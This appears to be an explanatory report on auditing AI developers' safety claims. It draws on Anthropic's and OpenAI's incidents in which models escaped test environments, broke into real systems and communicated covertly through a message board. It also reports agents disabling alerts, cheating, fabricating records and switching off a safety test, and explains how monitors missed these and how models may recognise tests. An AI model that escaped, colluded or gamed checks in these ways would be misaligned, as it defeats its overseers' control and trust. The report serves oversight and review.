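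In August, Anthropic raised its rating for this risk from "very low" in February to "low". It's hard to know how much that means. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz doubts that anyone has a strict definition of these terms. More usefully, Anthropic admitted that the discovery pointed to "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". A board should therefore trust the company's other ratings a little less, including those for safeguards with no reported problems. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic's trust had not used its power to request an outside review of the August report.

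### What the 141,006 runs were

Anthropic tests its models' hacking skills by having them break into made-up computer networks, some of which outside firms build. It believed that these exercises had no connection to the internet, and told its model Claude that they had none. But a misconfiguration had left exercises built by one of the firms, Irregular, connected to the internet, and in a few runs Claude broke into the systems of real organisations. In the worst case, it reached a database with several hundred rows of live data.

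Neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew about the incidents until OpenAI's disclosure of a similar failure prompted Anthropic to check its records. On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic began its search on July 23, stopped all its cyber evaluations that day, and had identified three incidents by July 24. It told Irregular and the affected organisations on July 27. The two it managed to reach had not noticed anything.

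Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 30, 2026) gives the number of runs searched as 141,006. Mowshowitz treats this as the number of times Claude had open, unintended access to the internet, but Anthropic more cautiously describes runs in which Claude "could have obtained internet access".

The search covered 141,006 runs, six of which involved break-ins, four of them at the same organisation. These numbers do not give a useful failure rate, because Anthropic did not say how many of the runs were online, or in how many the model had any reason to look beyond the exercise.

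The first search also missed a set of runs with internet access, which staff found in August while putting together transcripts for METR. Anthropic disclosed in a later assessment of the models' behaviour that these runs included a fourth incident, from January. The longest known gap was therefore about seven months, not the three that the July account implied. Anthropic said it had relied on AI agents for the first search because it had so many transcripts and wanted to disclose the incidents quickly.

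Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to hacking. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and passed 9.2 million transcripts to Claude for closer review. The search found the same four incidents and nothing else of similar severity. This is weak evidence that the search catches most incidents, because one that catches slightly less than half would still find all four about one time in 20. The search also looked only for internet access, so it could have missed other kinds of harm.

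Anthropic also revised its explanation of the incidents. In July, it wrote that Claude had treated real systems as part of the exercise because it believed they were simulated, and that the incidents were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. That conclusion relied heavily on the models' written reasoning. Anthropic later reran parts of the transcripts with altered evidence and examined the models' internal activity. It concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that favoured continuing. It also wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said.

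Human and automated reviewers should both treat a model's account of its own behaviour like any other statement from the party under review. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning after the fact, but they missed the incident that most worried the company. The monitors had classified the targets as simulated based on the model's reasoning.

Anthropic already had the transcripts that revealed the break-ins. It admitted on August 31 that its monitoring had missed evaluations, especially those run in other companies' environments. It had monitored some high-risk tests in real time, but had generally run automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts afterwards. According to ai.rud.is, the cyber incidents that led Anthropic to raise its rating for misalignment risk all occurred in traffic of which Anthropic sampled only 0.2%. A 0.2% sample of whole runs would have about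 a 1.4% chance of including at least one of the seven runs now known to involve break-ins.

Anthropic said it could have found the problem sooner by testing every route to the internet before an evaluation, watching the logs in real time, or reading transcripts or network logs more thoroughly. Testing the connection would have taken the least effort, since it only required trying to load a public web page from inside the exercise.

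US Representative Greg Casar wrote to Anthropic on September 2, after judging its reply to an August letter insufficient (Casar, 2026). He asked again whether anyone at Anthropic or Irregular had seen unusual activity before July 23, whether they had collected network logs, and who, if anyone, was supposed to review those logs. He also complained that Anthropic had not fully answered which time period, models and types of evaluation the 141,006 runs covered, or whether there were more than three incidents (there was a fourth).

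The most important question for an auditor is whether anyone had the job of reading the logs. Collecting them would have protected no one if nobody did, and if somebody did, the company needs to find out why that person missed the traffic.

METR has since agreed to investigate all four incidents. It has access to transcripts, including some from outside the period when the incidents occurred, and Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with it. The agreement initially runs for eight weeks, and the two organisations can extend it.

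Anthropic has also added a classifier to these tests that detects when a model unexpectedly gets online or tries to escape, blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. It has asked every outside organisation that tests unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to verify its network settings before each evaluation and to monitor the runs continuously. The company also searched recent evaluations in its own environments and found more misconfigurations that models had used, which showed that the problem wasn't confined to one supplier. None of these had led to a break-in elsewhere.

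### What OpenAI's staff knew before the Hugging Face breach

OpenAI's employees saw important parts of the problem weeks before it reached another company. The models involved were working as agents, acting on their own through software tools. OpenAI believed that its evaluation environment isolated them from the internet and that most of them could not communicate with each other. OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 lets readers reconstruct what staff learned and when.

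| Date in 2026 | What staff or monitoring found | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, as well as cases of forbidden internet access | The leaders who handled the July response did not know about the message board |
| June 27 | A security tool raised an alert about suspicious scanning, and responders traced it to a hacking evaluation whose agents were using the message board | On-call staff advised that OpenAI did not need to stop the evaluation |
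| July 5 | After an outage, responders found that agents had gained administrator-level control of an internal software service | OpenAI took the service offline, made repairs and resumed cyber evaluations on July 7 |
| July 19 | An alert flagged suspicious internal activity | OpenAI began to stop the evaluation and investigate |
| July 20 | Investigators connected the activity to a breach at Hugging Face | OpenAI told Hugging Face and disclosed its involvement publicly the next day |

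The agents were back on the internet by July 8 and compromised parts of Hugging Face's production systems between July 11 and 13. Hugging Face announced a breach on July 16, three days before the alert that led OpenAI to its own models. OpenAI contained the problem about eight weeks after the internal team's first observation. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents also got into other outside environments, including one belonging to a Modal Labs customer.

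The June 27 decision looks like a serious mistake in hindsight, but it may have seemed reasonable at the time. Scanning a network is normal behaviour in a hacking test, and on-call staff who stopped an evaluation for every such alert would struggle to run any. The May observation should have changed their assessment, because it showed that agents had already reached the internet when they weren't supposed to. It is unclear from OpenAI's account whether the on-call staff knew about it.

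Information also got lost within the incident response. Responders knew about the message board on June 27, but according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders responsible for the July 5 response were unaware of the board and its significance. An auditor would ask for the record of the June alert, a list of the people who received it, and any instructions about when to tell someone senior.

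The restart on July 7 was probably OpenAI's best chance to prevent the breach. By then the company knew that agents under test had taken control of part of its infrastructure. Staff removed exposed credentials, blocked the flaw they had found and rebuilt the service, which happened to erase the message board. These were sensible security repairs, but they didn't deal with the agents' tendency to look for ways to communicate and get online. OpenAI doesn't describe any requirement to show that the agents could no longer communicate or get online before the tests resumed, and within a day they were doing both.

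A release gate could have helped, even though the model was not intended for release. Before the restart, someone outside the evaluation team could have gathered every earlier alert about the same service and asked the people involved what they had seen. A rule requiring staff to stop the evaluation and notify a named executive after any forbidden internet access would have caught the problem in May. Auditors could also check a random sample of closed alerts to see whether the explanations still make sense alongside other reports about the same system.

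OpenAI's records contained more warnings than its staff had noticed. When it later reviewed the models' reasoning from a training run that contributed to the main model in the incident, it found rising rates of complex cheating and unauthorised communication between agents. This doesn't prove that routine monitoring would have caught either behaviour, because the review used a monitor that OpenAI had improved after the investigation to check for behaviour it already knew about.

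OpenAI has since locked away the weights of the main model and delayed its largest training runs. It is also centralising its incident response, using much more computing power to monitor models' reasoning, and imposing stricter alignment requirements throughout a model's development.

Outsiders have examined the models' behaviour more closely than the review failure. CrowdStrike, a security company, helped to validate OpenAI's key findings. Two people from METR and one from Redwood Research, both of which study AI safety, spent a total of six days at OpenAI. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026, reposted by beSpacific), mostly covers July 7 to 13, after staff had missed the signals in May and June. OpenAI conceded that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response, and said it was still reviewing how it responds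 to alignment incidents. Almost all public information about who noticed what therefore comes from the company.

### Missing scope, untested controls and unread logs

Each case involved several weaknesses, and fixing one would not necessarily have fixed the others.

| Case | Missing scope | Untested control | Unread or misjudged records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's feedback platforms | The February risk report did not consider them | Nobody established that the classifiers ran there | No flags existed, but the conversations did |
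| Anthropic's cyber evaluations | Monitoring largely missed tests in other companies' environments | Nobody confirmed that the internet was off | Staff reviewed only a sample of transcripts |
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | Agents under test lacked the safeguards on released products | OpenAI resumed testing before it had reliable isolation | Staff saw warnings but did not connect them or stop the tests |

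The main failure on the feedback platforms was one of scope. Anthropic's classifiers didn't cover those 133 million exchanges, so more accurate classifiers would not have protected any of them. ai.rud.is describes a smaller example from the August risk report. An employee whose AI use Anthropic wasn't logging gave an agent an open-ended task on a computer cluster with very sensitive resources. Outdated instructions led the agent to start further agents with their permission checks turned off, and one of these deleted a large number of jobs. Staff found out because the jobs were missing. Anthropic thinks the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm this. A completeness test that started from the cluster's own records might have revealed the agents sooner.

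The right test for an untested control depends on how the control might fail. Irregular's exercises had an open internet connection, which a simple check would have found. OpenAI's environment might have passed that check, because its models exploited previously unknown software flaws. A developer testing models that can find such flaws needs a person or an automated system ready to stop the run, because the barrier may fail.

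In June, OpenAI had an alert and people investigated it within the existing process, so more logging would have helped little. The investigators needed to know about the May observation and to have clear grounds for stopping the test. Anthropic had a similar problem with its training environments, the simulated tasks on which it trains models. Automated monitors flagged some of these tasks as faulty, but human reviewers dismissed the flags as false alarms, so the tasks stayed in use longer than they should have.

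False alarms are a serious problem, and companies have to filter them. Mowshowitz describes a two-stage monitor for Anthropic's internal traffic that ends with staff reading about 50 cases a week. The second stage reduces false alarms by a factor of about 185, but in two of the reported results it also discards most of the real problems. Auditors should therefore sample some of the alerts that software or staff have discarded. If they look only at the cases that reached a researcher, they will learn how well researchers handle alerts, but not how many real problems the filter discarded.

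Neither company found its break-ins through a scheduled review. Anthropic searched because OpenAI had gone public, then found the fourth incident while preparing files for METR. This suggests that outside reviewers can help with little effort even before they begin work, because a team asked to hand over a complete set of records may discover that its own set is incomplete.

### What the disclosed cases leave unknown

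The law firm Lowenstein cautioned that two disclosures by AI developers in nine days do not establish an industry pattern. The feedback-platform gap is a third case, but it comes from one of the same two companies. All three are public because someone looked for a problem, found one and published it, so they can't show how often safeguards fail across the industry.

These failures alone can't show how often internal review fails, because companies rarely publish how many problems their reviewers caught early. The public evidence is compatible with reviewers catching ten serious gaps for every one they miss, which would be a decent record for a young field, or one for every ten they miss, which would be alarming.

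The cases do not show that Anthropic and OpenAI are less careful than other developers. The Next Web found that no rival had published anything comparable to Anthropic's account of its own safeguards. A company that has reported no failures may have better controls, or it may have searched less or not disclosed what it found. If regulators and customers punish only the companies that disclose failures, other companies will have a reason not to look for them.

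The known failures are also probably easier to find than the unknown ones. The break-ins left transcripts, and the deleted jobs angered or at least puzzled users. Anthropic could investigate the classifier gap only because it still had the conversations. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic plans to keep data from its most capable models for 30 days, including data from customers whose data is currently deleted immediately. A search of 30 days of records for the effects of an eleven-month gap would miss about ten months of the gap.

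Anthropic has encouraged other developers to search their own evaluation records, as it did. An internal auditor could begin with the settings that disable classifiers, the network connections of every test environment, and closed alerts involving unexpected internet access. The auditor should record how many systems the search covered and publish the result even if it finds nothing, because nobody outside these companies knows how many such searches find no failures.

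## Reviewing the argument that a model is safe enough

A safety file can be complete and accurate and still not justify releasing a model. Suppose a team gives a model 400 simulated office tasks, each with an opportunity to do harm, and the model does no harm in any of them. The team reports this honestly and concludes that the model has no harmful aims. A reviewer could rerun all 400 tasks and get the same result without learning whether the model behaved well only because it recognised the tests. The reviewer therefore also has to examine whether the results support the team's conclusion.

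### Taking the argument apart

The reviewer should begin by writing the conclusion in one sentence that names the model, the use, the harm and the level of risk. "Claude Opus 4.6 is safe" is too vague to review. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on that model, from February 2026, reaches a narrower conclusion, that there is a very low but not negligible risk that the model will act on its own in ways that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. What Anthropic calls sabotage risk excludes harm that people deliberately use the model to cause, so a board that wants to know about the risk of people using the model to make bioweapons needs a separate argument.

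The reviewer then lists everything that must be true for the conclusion to follow, including anything the authors didn't write down. Anthropic relied on four claims about Opus 4.6:

- Its current training methods are unlikely to produce a model with dangerous aims that it pursues consistently.
- Its alignment assessment, a set of tests and investigations of the model's aims, found no evidence of such aims.
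- The model is very unlikely to be able to hide such aims from the assessment.
- The model is limited at reasoning out of sight and at carrying out long plans, so security and monitoring would make ambitious sabotage very difficult.

The second claim gives little support to the conclusion without the third, and METR, which reviewed the report, rated itself "uncertain" about the third. METR also found that the part of the report about which later models the conclusion would cover left out a necessary assumption, that no other major AI developer uses Claude at scale. The assumption is needed because another company might have weaker safeguards.

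The reviewer also needs to work out how the claims combine. If a conclusion depends on four independent claims and the reviewer is 90% sure of each, the chance that all four are true is only about 66% (0.9⁴). Safeguards that back each other up increase confidence instead. If a monitor and a human each miss 10% of harmful actions, and their mistakes are unrelated, only 1% of the actions get past both. But if the human misses half of what the monitor misses, perhaps because the same excuse fools both, 5% get past. METR raised a similar concern about Opus 4.6. Anthropic's arguments about three of the eight routes to catastrophe it analysed depended on the same alignment assessment, which METR did not think was sensitive enough.

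For each claim, the reviewer asks what the evidence would look like if the claim were false. Say a reviewer starts with a 5% suspicion that a model has harmful aims, and a well-behaved model passes the tests 95% of the time. If a model with harmful aims would pass only 10% of the time, a pass cuts the suspicion to about 0.6%. If a model with harmful aims can recognise tests and would pass 90% of the time, a pass cuts the suspicion only to about 4.7%. Adding more tests of the same kind won't help much in that case, because the harmful model can recognise those too.

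The people who write a safety argument can do part of the reviewers' work themselves. Anthropic trained three versions of an internal model to sabotage the company, for example by deleting data, to test whether its alignment audits could detect this. These models sabotaged openly, so even a perfect detection rate would be little evidence that the audits could catch a model that hid what it was doing. Anthropic's risk report on Claude Mythos Preview includes a section on observations that could change the company's assessment, which gives reviewers something specific to look for.

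The reviewer also has to look for evidence the authors left out. The reviewer can start by asking them for the strongest evidence against their conclusion, and should then look in places the authors did not choose, such as incident logs, abandoned tests, comments on early drafts and conversations with people who worked on the model. Authors often leave things out innocently, because they dealt with a problem months ago and have stopped thinking about it.

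Finally, the reviewer should estimate the risk before seeing the authors' estimate, since people who have seen a number tend to stay close to it. A colleague can remove the conclusion and ratings from the draft before passing it on. The estimate can be rough, such as "1% to 5% over the next six months", with a note of what would change it. Anthropic wrote in 2025 that it did not understand the routes to catastrophe well enough for its staff to agree on a precise probability. That is a fair reason not to publish one, but a private range is still useful. If the reviewer wrote 5% and the authors meant 0.1%, they can work out which claim they disagree about. In its published reviews, METR rates how far it agrees with each of Anthropic's claims but doesn't include a numerical estimate of this kind.

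### The 2025 pilot

Anthropic first had a full argument of this kind reviewed in 2025. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) describes the exercise as practice for a requirement that would apply only to more capable models. Anthropic (2025) concluded that the sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4 was very low but not negligible. It gave three main reasons: the model was unreliable at highly complex tasks, could not reliably hide its reasoning during complex tasks, and was unlikely to have dangerous goals that lasted from one interaction to the next. After each claim, Anthropic considered whether deception by the model could have distorted the evidence.

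The internal reviewers were Daniel Ziegler and Evan Hubinger of Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team, which was separate from the authors. They could read everything Anthropic later redacted from the public version. *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, an account from Anthropic's side, describes how the team used the same information as the authors to check the facts, reanalyse many of the results and write a critique. The team disputed some of the framing but agreed with the conclusion.

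The outside reviewer was METR. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic gave it the unredacted report, a draft of the internal team's review, samples of data from the alignment tests, and the evidence behind an earlier decision that Opus 4 was below a capability threshold. METR sent Anthropic a checklist of ten assumptions it wanted to rely on and asked the company to confirm or deny each one. For example, it asked whether Anthropic had withheld anything that researchers would consider essential for judging the model's dangerous abilities.

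METR asked to check the answers by interviewing employees who hadn't seen them. It had done only one interview when it published, and found no substantial inconsistencies. One interview is a small check on ten assumptions, but the possibility of interviews may have made the company answer more carefully.

The checklist led to the most important correction of the pilot. Opus 4 writes out its reasoning before it answers, and Anthropic's monitors check that reasoning for signs of bad intentions. If training had penalised the model for writing down bad intentions, it might have learned to keep them out of its reasoning and still act on them. Anthropic first told METR that this training pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated and found that it might not have been. Anthropic revised parts of the report and moved away from this kind of training in its next models,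 Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5. Bowman and colleagues say the work with both review teams helped support changes to training.

METR's other objections were mostly to Anthropic's reasoning. Anthropic had treated Opus 4's weakness to jailbreaks as a sign that it could not carry out complex plans, but METR thought the two were almost unrelated. A more serious disagreement was about hidden motives. Anthropic argued that a model would need to plan a deception in its written reasoning, where somebody would probably notice. METR replied that a simple deception might not need planning, because training could teach a model to recognise a test or avoid mentioning a goal without any written reasoning. METR considered this unlikely to matter in a model as limited as Opus 4, and still agreed that the risk was low.

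An earlier draft of METR's review contained six significant objections and 17 minor ones. The final version had three significant and nine minor ones, some of them new. Anthropic wrote that its edits mainly clarified the existing situation and did not introduce new safeguards, so the drop doesn't show that the model had become safer. A board that sees the number of objections fall should ask whether the company changed its safeguards or only its explanation of them.

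### METR's reviews of the Opus 4.6 reports

In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, METR agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low but had two major objections. One was that the alignment assessment might have missed problems. METR listed examples of clear misbehaviour, some of which the assessment had not caught. For instance, while measuring how long a task each model could complete, METR found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated, compared with five for Opus 4.5, although it had not checked the two models in exactly the same way. If the assessment had missed minor misbehaviour, it might also have missed something worse. Anthropic had also not analysed in depth how often the model recognised that it was being tested, or whether this changed its behaviour.

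METR also objected that Anthropic had little evidence of what Opus 4.6 could not do. The company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees about whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. Three said this was likely and two said it was already possible. Anthropic contacted those five for clarification, then reported that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold.

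Asking questions eased some of METR's concerns. Anthropic had used Opus 4.5 to read the tasks on which it trained Opus 4.6 and score each from 0 to 100 for whether it might reward seeking power. No task scored above 18. METR learned that the scan had failed to run on 4% of the tasks, but that people had done a basic check of those. Anthropic also told METR that one of its sabotage tests had faults that probably made Opus 4.6 look more capable of sabotage than it was. This made METR slightly less worried about that result, but slightly more worried about undetected faults in the other tests. Other reviewers should also treat such faults as a reason to worry about the remaining tests, because even a mistake that exaggerates the danger is a sign of careless testing.

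In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR judged Anthropic's evidence too weak to support the conclusion. METR found two steps missing from the argument. First, Anthropic treated AI research as an early warning for every other field, assuming that if a model could not automate AI research, it could not yet automate dangerous work in biology or hacking either. METR thought this was probably right but that Anthropic needed to argue for it. Second, Anthropic considered only full automation, but AI progress could still speed up enormously if models ran all the experiments and people only chose the direction.

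The survey had problems that the summary did not show. The lowest probability employees could choose was "less than 50%". An employee who thought the chance was 40% and one who thought it was almost zero would have ticked the same box, so even 16 such answers could not show that the risk was very low. The form also described the survey's purpose as helping to rule the capability in or out, and included questions about abilities "that we don't expect to see".

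METR then found that one of the five employees Anthropic had contacted never directly answered the question, though Anthropic had counted this person as a no. METR had made the same mistake in its review of the sabotage report, where it wrote that all five had changed their answers. It found the error only when it asked for more detail in the second review, and it still saw only summaries of the follow-up conversations. A reviewer with access to the original messages could have counted the answers in a few minutes.

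In both reviews, METR's agreement with Anthropic depended partly on what had happened since the release. It would have been less confident about sabotage, for example, if Opus 4.6 had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. This kind of evidence doesn't exist before a release, so a reviewer at that stage should ask whether the argument would hold without it.

METR published two versions of each review, an original covering what Anthropic first wrote and an update that takes account of Anthropic's response. For the sabotage report, METR reviewed the text of February 11, 2026 and then a revised text that it received on March 3. For the section on automated research, it finished both versions on April 27 and based the updated one on changes it expected Anthropic to make. METR (2026) promised another review of either text if the public version ended up different in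 ways that affected its opinions.

METR recommends reading the original version of the automated-research review. In the updated version, for example, METR dropped its objection about the miscounted employee because it expected Anthropic to correct the count, and explained this only in a footnote and an appendix. Someone who read only the updated summary could overestimate how reliable Anthropic's drafts are before an outsider checks them. For the same reason, a company should keep both the original and updated versions of its internal reviews.

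In October 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's August risk report, with a similar result. According to Mowshowitz's summary, METR questioned the methodology but affirmed that the risk was low.

### Internal and outside reviewers

Internal reviewers usually see more than external ones, and see it sooner. The Stress-Testing team could work directly with the authors' information, and METR received a draft of the team's review soon after starting its own. METR had to send requests and wait for answers, and it could not directly verify Anthropic's figures for the growth in computing behind its models. Its first review took about ten weeks, a large part of the roughly 110 days between major releases.

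| Report | Time METR took | METR on the risk | METR on the argument | Objections after Anthropic's revisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4 pilot (2025) | 10 weeks | Agreed that it was low | Mostly adequate | 23 fell to 12 |
| Opus 4.6 sabotage report (2026) | 3 weeks | Agreed that it was very low | Several parts were weak | METR removed 8 |
| Automated-research section (2026) | 7 weeks | Agreed that it was very low | Inadequate | METR removed 2 |

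An outsider can get much better access if a company allows it. By autumn 2026, METR had spent about 11 weeks working with Anthropic's internal data and interviewing employees for a separate study of how fast the company's models improve. *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Scripps News) reports that Anthropic's redactions limited how METR could communicate its more detailed estimates. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder for others to check, according to *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (ETV Bharat, 2026). He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers speed up.

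Outsiders should find it easier to be candid, since Anthropic doesn't pay their salaries. METR is funded by donations and does not accept payment for its reviews. But AI companies give it access to their models and free use of them, which it also needs for its own research, so a company could hurt METR by withdrawing these. In the two Opus 4.6 reviews, Anthropic could also veto publication. It did not use the veto, and the only change it obtained was to the wording of one minor objection, which METR revised to reveal less about how the model had changed. METR wants future agreements to allow only the removal of sensitive information. A developer that wants the public to believe its reviewers should accept this limit, because nobody outside can tell how a veto affects what reviewers choose to write.

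METR, an outside reviewer, published corrections to the wrong answer about training pressure, the miscounted employee and the missing steps in the argument about automated research. Finding these problems depended more on a willingness to keep asking what a summary was based on than on access to secret data. The Stress-Testing team may have caught as much or more, but internal reviewers often get problems fixed in conversation before anybody writes them down, so ranking the two by their published findings would be unfair.

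An outside reviewer can also tell the public whether redactions hide anything important. METR examined the five redactions in the Opus 4.6 sabotage report and found that they had little influence on its conclusions. In the 2025 pilot, METR persuaded Anthropic to publish a summary of some redacted information about how its models differed. An internal team can make the same recommendations, but readers have less reason to believe it when it says the redactions are harmless.

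Developers should use both internal and outside reviewers, at different times. The internal team can challenge the first draft while there is still time to run another experiment. The outside reviewer should receive the internal review with the draft, as METR did, and spend most of its time on the claims that the internal team accepted without seeing the original records.

### Claude reviews Anthropic's report

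In August 2026, Anthropic tried a third kind of reviewer, its own model Claude Mythos 5. The Next Web reports that the company gave the model, one of its strongest, access to internal Slack channels, documents and code. In a review that took 24 minutes, Anthropic asked it to check whether the draft risk report misrepresented, omitted or over-redacted what the company knew.

Claude began by pointing out that it was a Claude model reviewing an assessment of Claude models. It called the section it reviewed candid and largely faithful, then made three criticisms:

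- Part of the text was more reassuring than the full record justified.
- A mechanism for keeping certain data out of training had failed repeatedly, and some evaluations had leaked into the training data. A model that has trained on a test may do well on it without behaving as well elsewhere.
- Anthropic had redacted the whole of an incident that Claude considered among the most informative about the models' alignment, when it could have published a less detailed account.

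Anthropic published the criticisms and called them fair. It said the first two deserved more detail but it had run out of time. Lack of time is a poor excuse, because the review takes less than half an hour and a company can run it on the first draft and again after every major revision.

The best reason to use a model is that it can search more widely than people can. People reviewing a 186-page report cannot read thousands of messages to see whether colleagues privately disagreed with it. Claude found that senior people had argued for and against the decision to raise the company's risk rating, which an employee might have been reluctant to write in a public document. But if staff learn that a model may read their messages and publish what it finds, some will have their frankest conversations elsewhere.

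When a model reviews another model from the same company, its conflict of interest is harder to deal with than a human reviewer's, because changing who pays the reviewer can't remove it. Models from one company have similar training, so they may find the same bad excuses convincing. When Anthropic tested new monitors on its hacking incidents, the monitors accepted a model's own reasoning that its targets were simulated. A reviewing model with harmful aims would also have a reason to make related models look safe, and the access it needs for a review would be useful for sabotage. The reviewing model should be able to read files but not change them, and security staff should keep a record of everything it opens. The record would also show how much it had searched in 24 minutes.

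Claude's criticisms are useful even to someone who distrusts Claude, because an engineer can independently check whether the data mechanism failed. Claude's praise is much weaker evidence, since confirming that a report leaves out nothing important would mean repeating the whole search. The criticisms don't prove that Claude was honest, because a model trying to gain trust might offer a few modest complaints and omit a serious one.

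A company can partly measure this before the review by removing 20 known problems from copies of the draft, one at a time, and checking whether the model notices each omission. If it notices all 20, the company can be 95% confident that it misses less than about 14% of similar problems. The test cannot rule out that the model recognises the exercise, or that it hides only the problems that matter to it.

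METR recommended in its review of the sabotage report that Anthropic use several different models for important reviews, and ideally have people check the models' judgements. A model from another developer would be less likely to share Claude's faults. Few companies would send their private messages to a competitor's servers, but they could run a model with publicly released weights on their own computers. Such a model might be less capable. People should follow up what the models find, and a favourable review from a model should not count as anyone's approval.

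### A one-page review

A hypothetical developer wants to let a coding agent work on the software it uses to train new models. The developer argues: "The agent may edit the training code from March 1. The risk that it makes an unnoticed harmful change in the following three months is very low. It made no harmful changes in 400 test tasks, our monitor catches harmful changes, and an engineer approves every change before it takes effect."

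The reviewer fills in the page below and gives separate verdicts on the argument and the risk. METR's reviews of Opus 4.6 show why both are necessary. A weak argument can have a true conclusion, and a decision-maker who hears only that the reviewer agreed with the conclusion will not know that the evidence was poor.

| Item | Reviewer's entry |
|---|---|
| Conclusion | From March 1 to May 31, there is a very low risk that the agent makes a harmful change to the training code that nobody notices |
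| Reviewer's estimate before seeing the authors' | 1% to 5%, based on the agent's access and its record on other projects |
| Claim 1: the agent does not try to make harmful changes | Evidence: none in 400 test tasks. If the claim were false, an agent that recognised the tests could produce the same result. In 130 tasks, its written reasoning mentioned that it might be in a test. Weak |
| Claim 2: the monitor catches harmful changes | Evidence: it caught 46 of 50 that engineers planted. If the claim were false, it would miss changes that a model had tried to disguise. The reviewer had a model write 50 of those, and the monitor caught 31. Weak |
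| Claim 3: an engineer approves every change | Evidence: a written policy. If the claim were false, the code records would show changes without approval. They show 212 out of 9,400 in January. False |
| Unwritten claim: engineers notice harmful changes when they approve code | Evidence: none. The reviewer planted ten in a test copy of the code, and engineers approved four. Weak |
| Evidence left out | In December, the agent switched off a failing safety test and described this as a repair. Staff discussed it in a message channel, but the authors didn't mention it |
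| Verdict on the argument | Does not support the conclusion |
| Verdict on the risk | 3% to 8% if nothing changes, and perhaps 1% to 2% with the changes below |
| Changes requested | Block any change without an approval. Require a second engineer to read changes to the training code. Improve the monitor and test it on 50 new disguised changes |
| What would change the reviewer's mind | The agent behaves equally well in tasks it cannot distinguish from real work, or the improved monitor catches at least 48 of the 50 |
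| Not seen | The agent's training data, and messages in private channels |
| Reviewer's interests | Has not worked on the agent. Owns company shares |

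## Keeping a review valid while the model changes

The reviewer of the coding agent judged its risk for the period from March 1 to May 31. By April, the company might have retrained the agent, connected it to the internet or loosened a monitor that kept raising false alarms. The review would then describe an agent that the company no longer used.

### Why findings expire

Developers publish useful figures about new models and outdated tests, but very little that isolates the effect of new tools, wider access or changed safeguards. Some of the numbers here are therefore only illustrations.

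New weights are the most obvious reason for a finding to expire. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* covers Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models, as did the February 2026 risk report it examined. When METR published its review on May 8, Anthropic was already running the more capable Mythos Preview, which neither document covered. Even if METR's conclusion about Opus 4.6 was right, a director could learn little from it about Mythos Preview, which by then was the model that mattered most.

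The same weights can also do more with new tools or prompts. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of solving each of a set of hacking tasks in one attempt. If engineers let it try each task ten times and add a tool that recognises a correct answer, it could solve about 89% of them (1 − 0.8¹⁰), assuming the attempts are independent. A model can also do more with more computing. In Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the commentator Peter Wildeford guesses that AI companies use their models with something like 10,000 times more computing than ordinary users do. Even if that is far too high, a test with an ordinary user's amount of computing may badly understate what the model can do inside the company.

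Wider access creates more chances for something to go wrong. If one exchange in 200,000 gives serious help to an attacker, 300 testers with 100 exchanges each per week would produce one such exchange about every seven weeks. At 12 million exchanges a month, the average on Anthropic's feedback platforms, there would be 60 a month. New users may also behave differently from existing ones. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (December 3, 2026) warns that the company's internal use reflects its researchers' habits, so findings from it may not apply elsewhere.

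A change to a safeguard can invalidate a finding even if the model stays the same. The monitor and human described earlier make unrelated mistakes and together let through only 1% of harmful actions, but removing either one would raise that to 10%. The model's behavior in the months before the change may not help predict its behavior afterward, because a safeguard that blocks bad actions also hides what the model would have done without it, as OpenAI points out. Outsiders may learn of such a change late. Anthropic promises either to keep to the safeguards in its risk reports or to track and report noteworthy changes, but it generally reports them in the next risk report.

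Sometimes the model stays the same but reviewers learn something new about it. OpenAI found that an agent had disabled security alerts because it interpreted a user's instruction not to send Slack messages as also covering monitoring notifications. The company's AI agents that search for misbehaviour have also caught models using other people's credentials and fabricating replacement records without telling the user. Reviewers can easily miss such behaviour if it is rare. If an agent does something harmful in one task in 10,000, a review with 400 test tasks has about a 4% chance of seeing it. For a 95% chance, the reviewer would need almost 30,000 tasks.

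Tests also become less informative as models improve. METR measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a task takes people when the model succeeds at it 50% of the time. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, METR put the time horizon of an early version of Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, with a 95% interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. Only five of METR's 228 tasks take people that long. A model that passed all five could have a true success rate on such tasks anywhere from about 55% to 100%, so the test could not separate a fairly good model from a nearly perfect one. The problem seems to persist in METR's November update on public models, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Its full title describes these capabilities as also "getting harder to measure".

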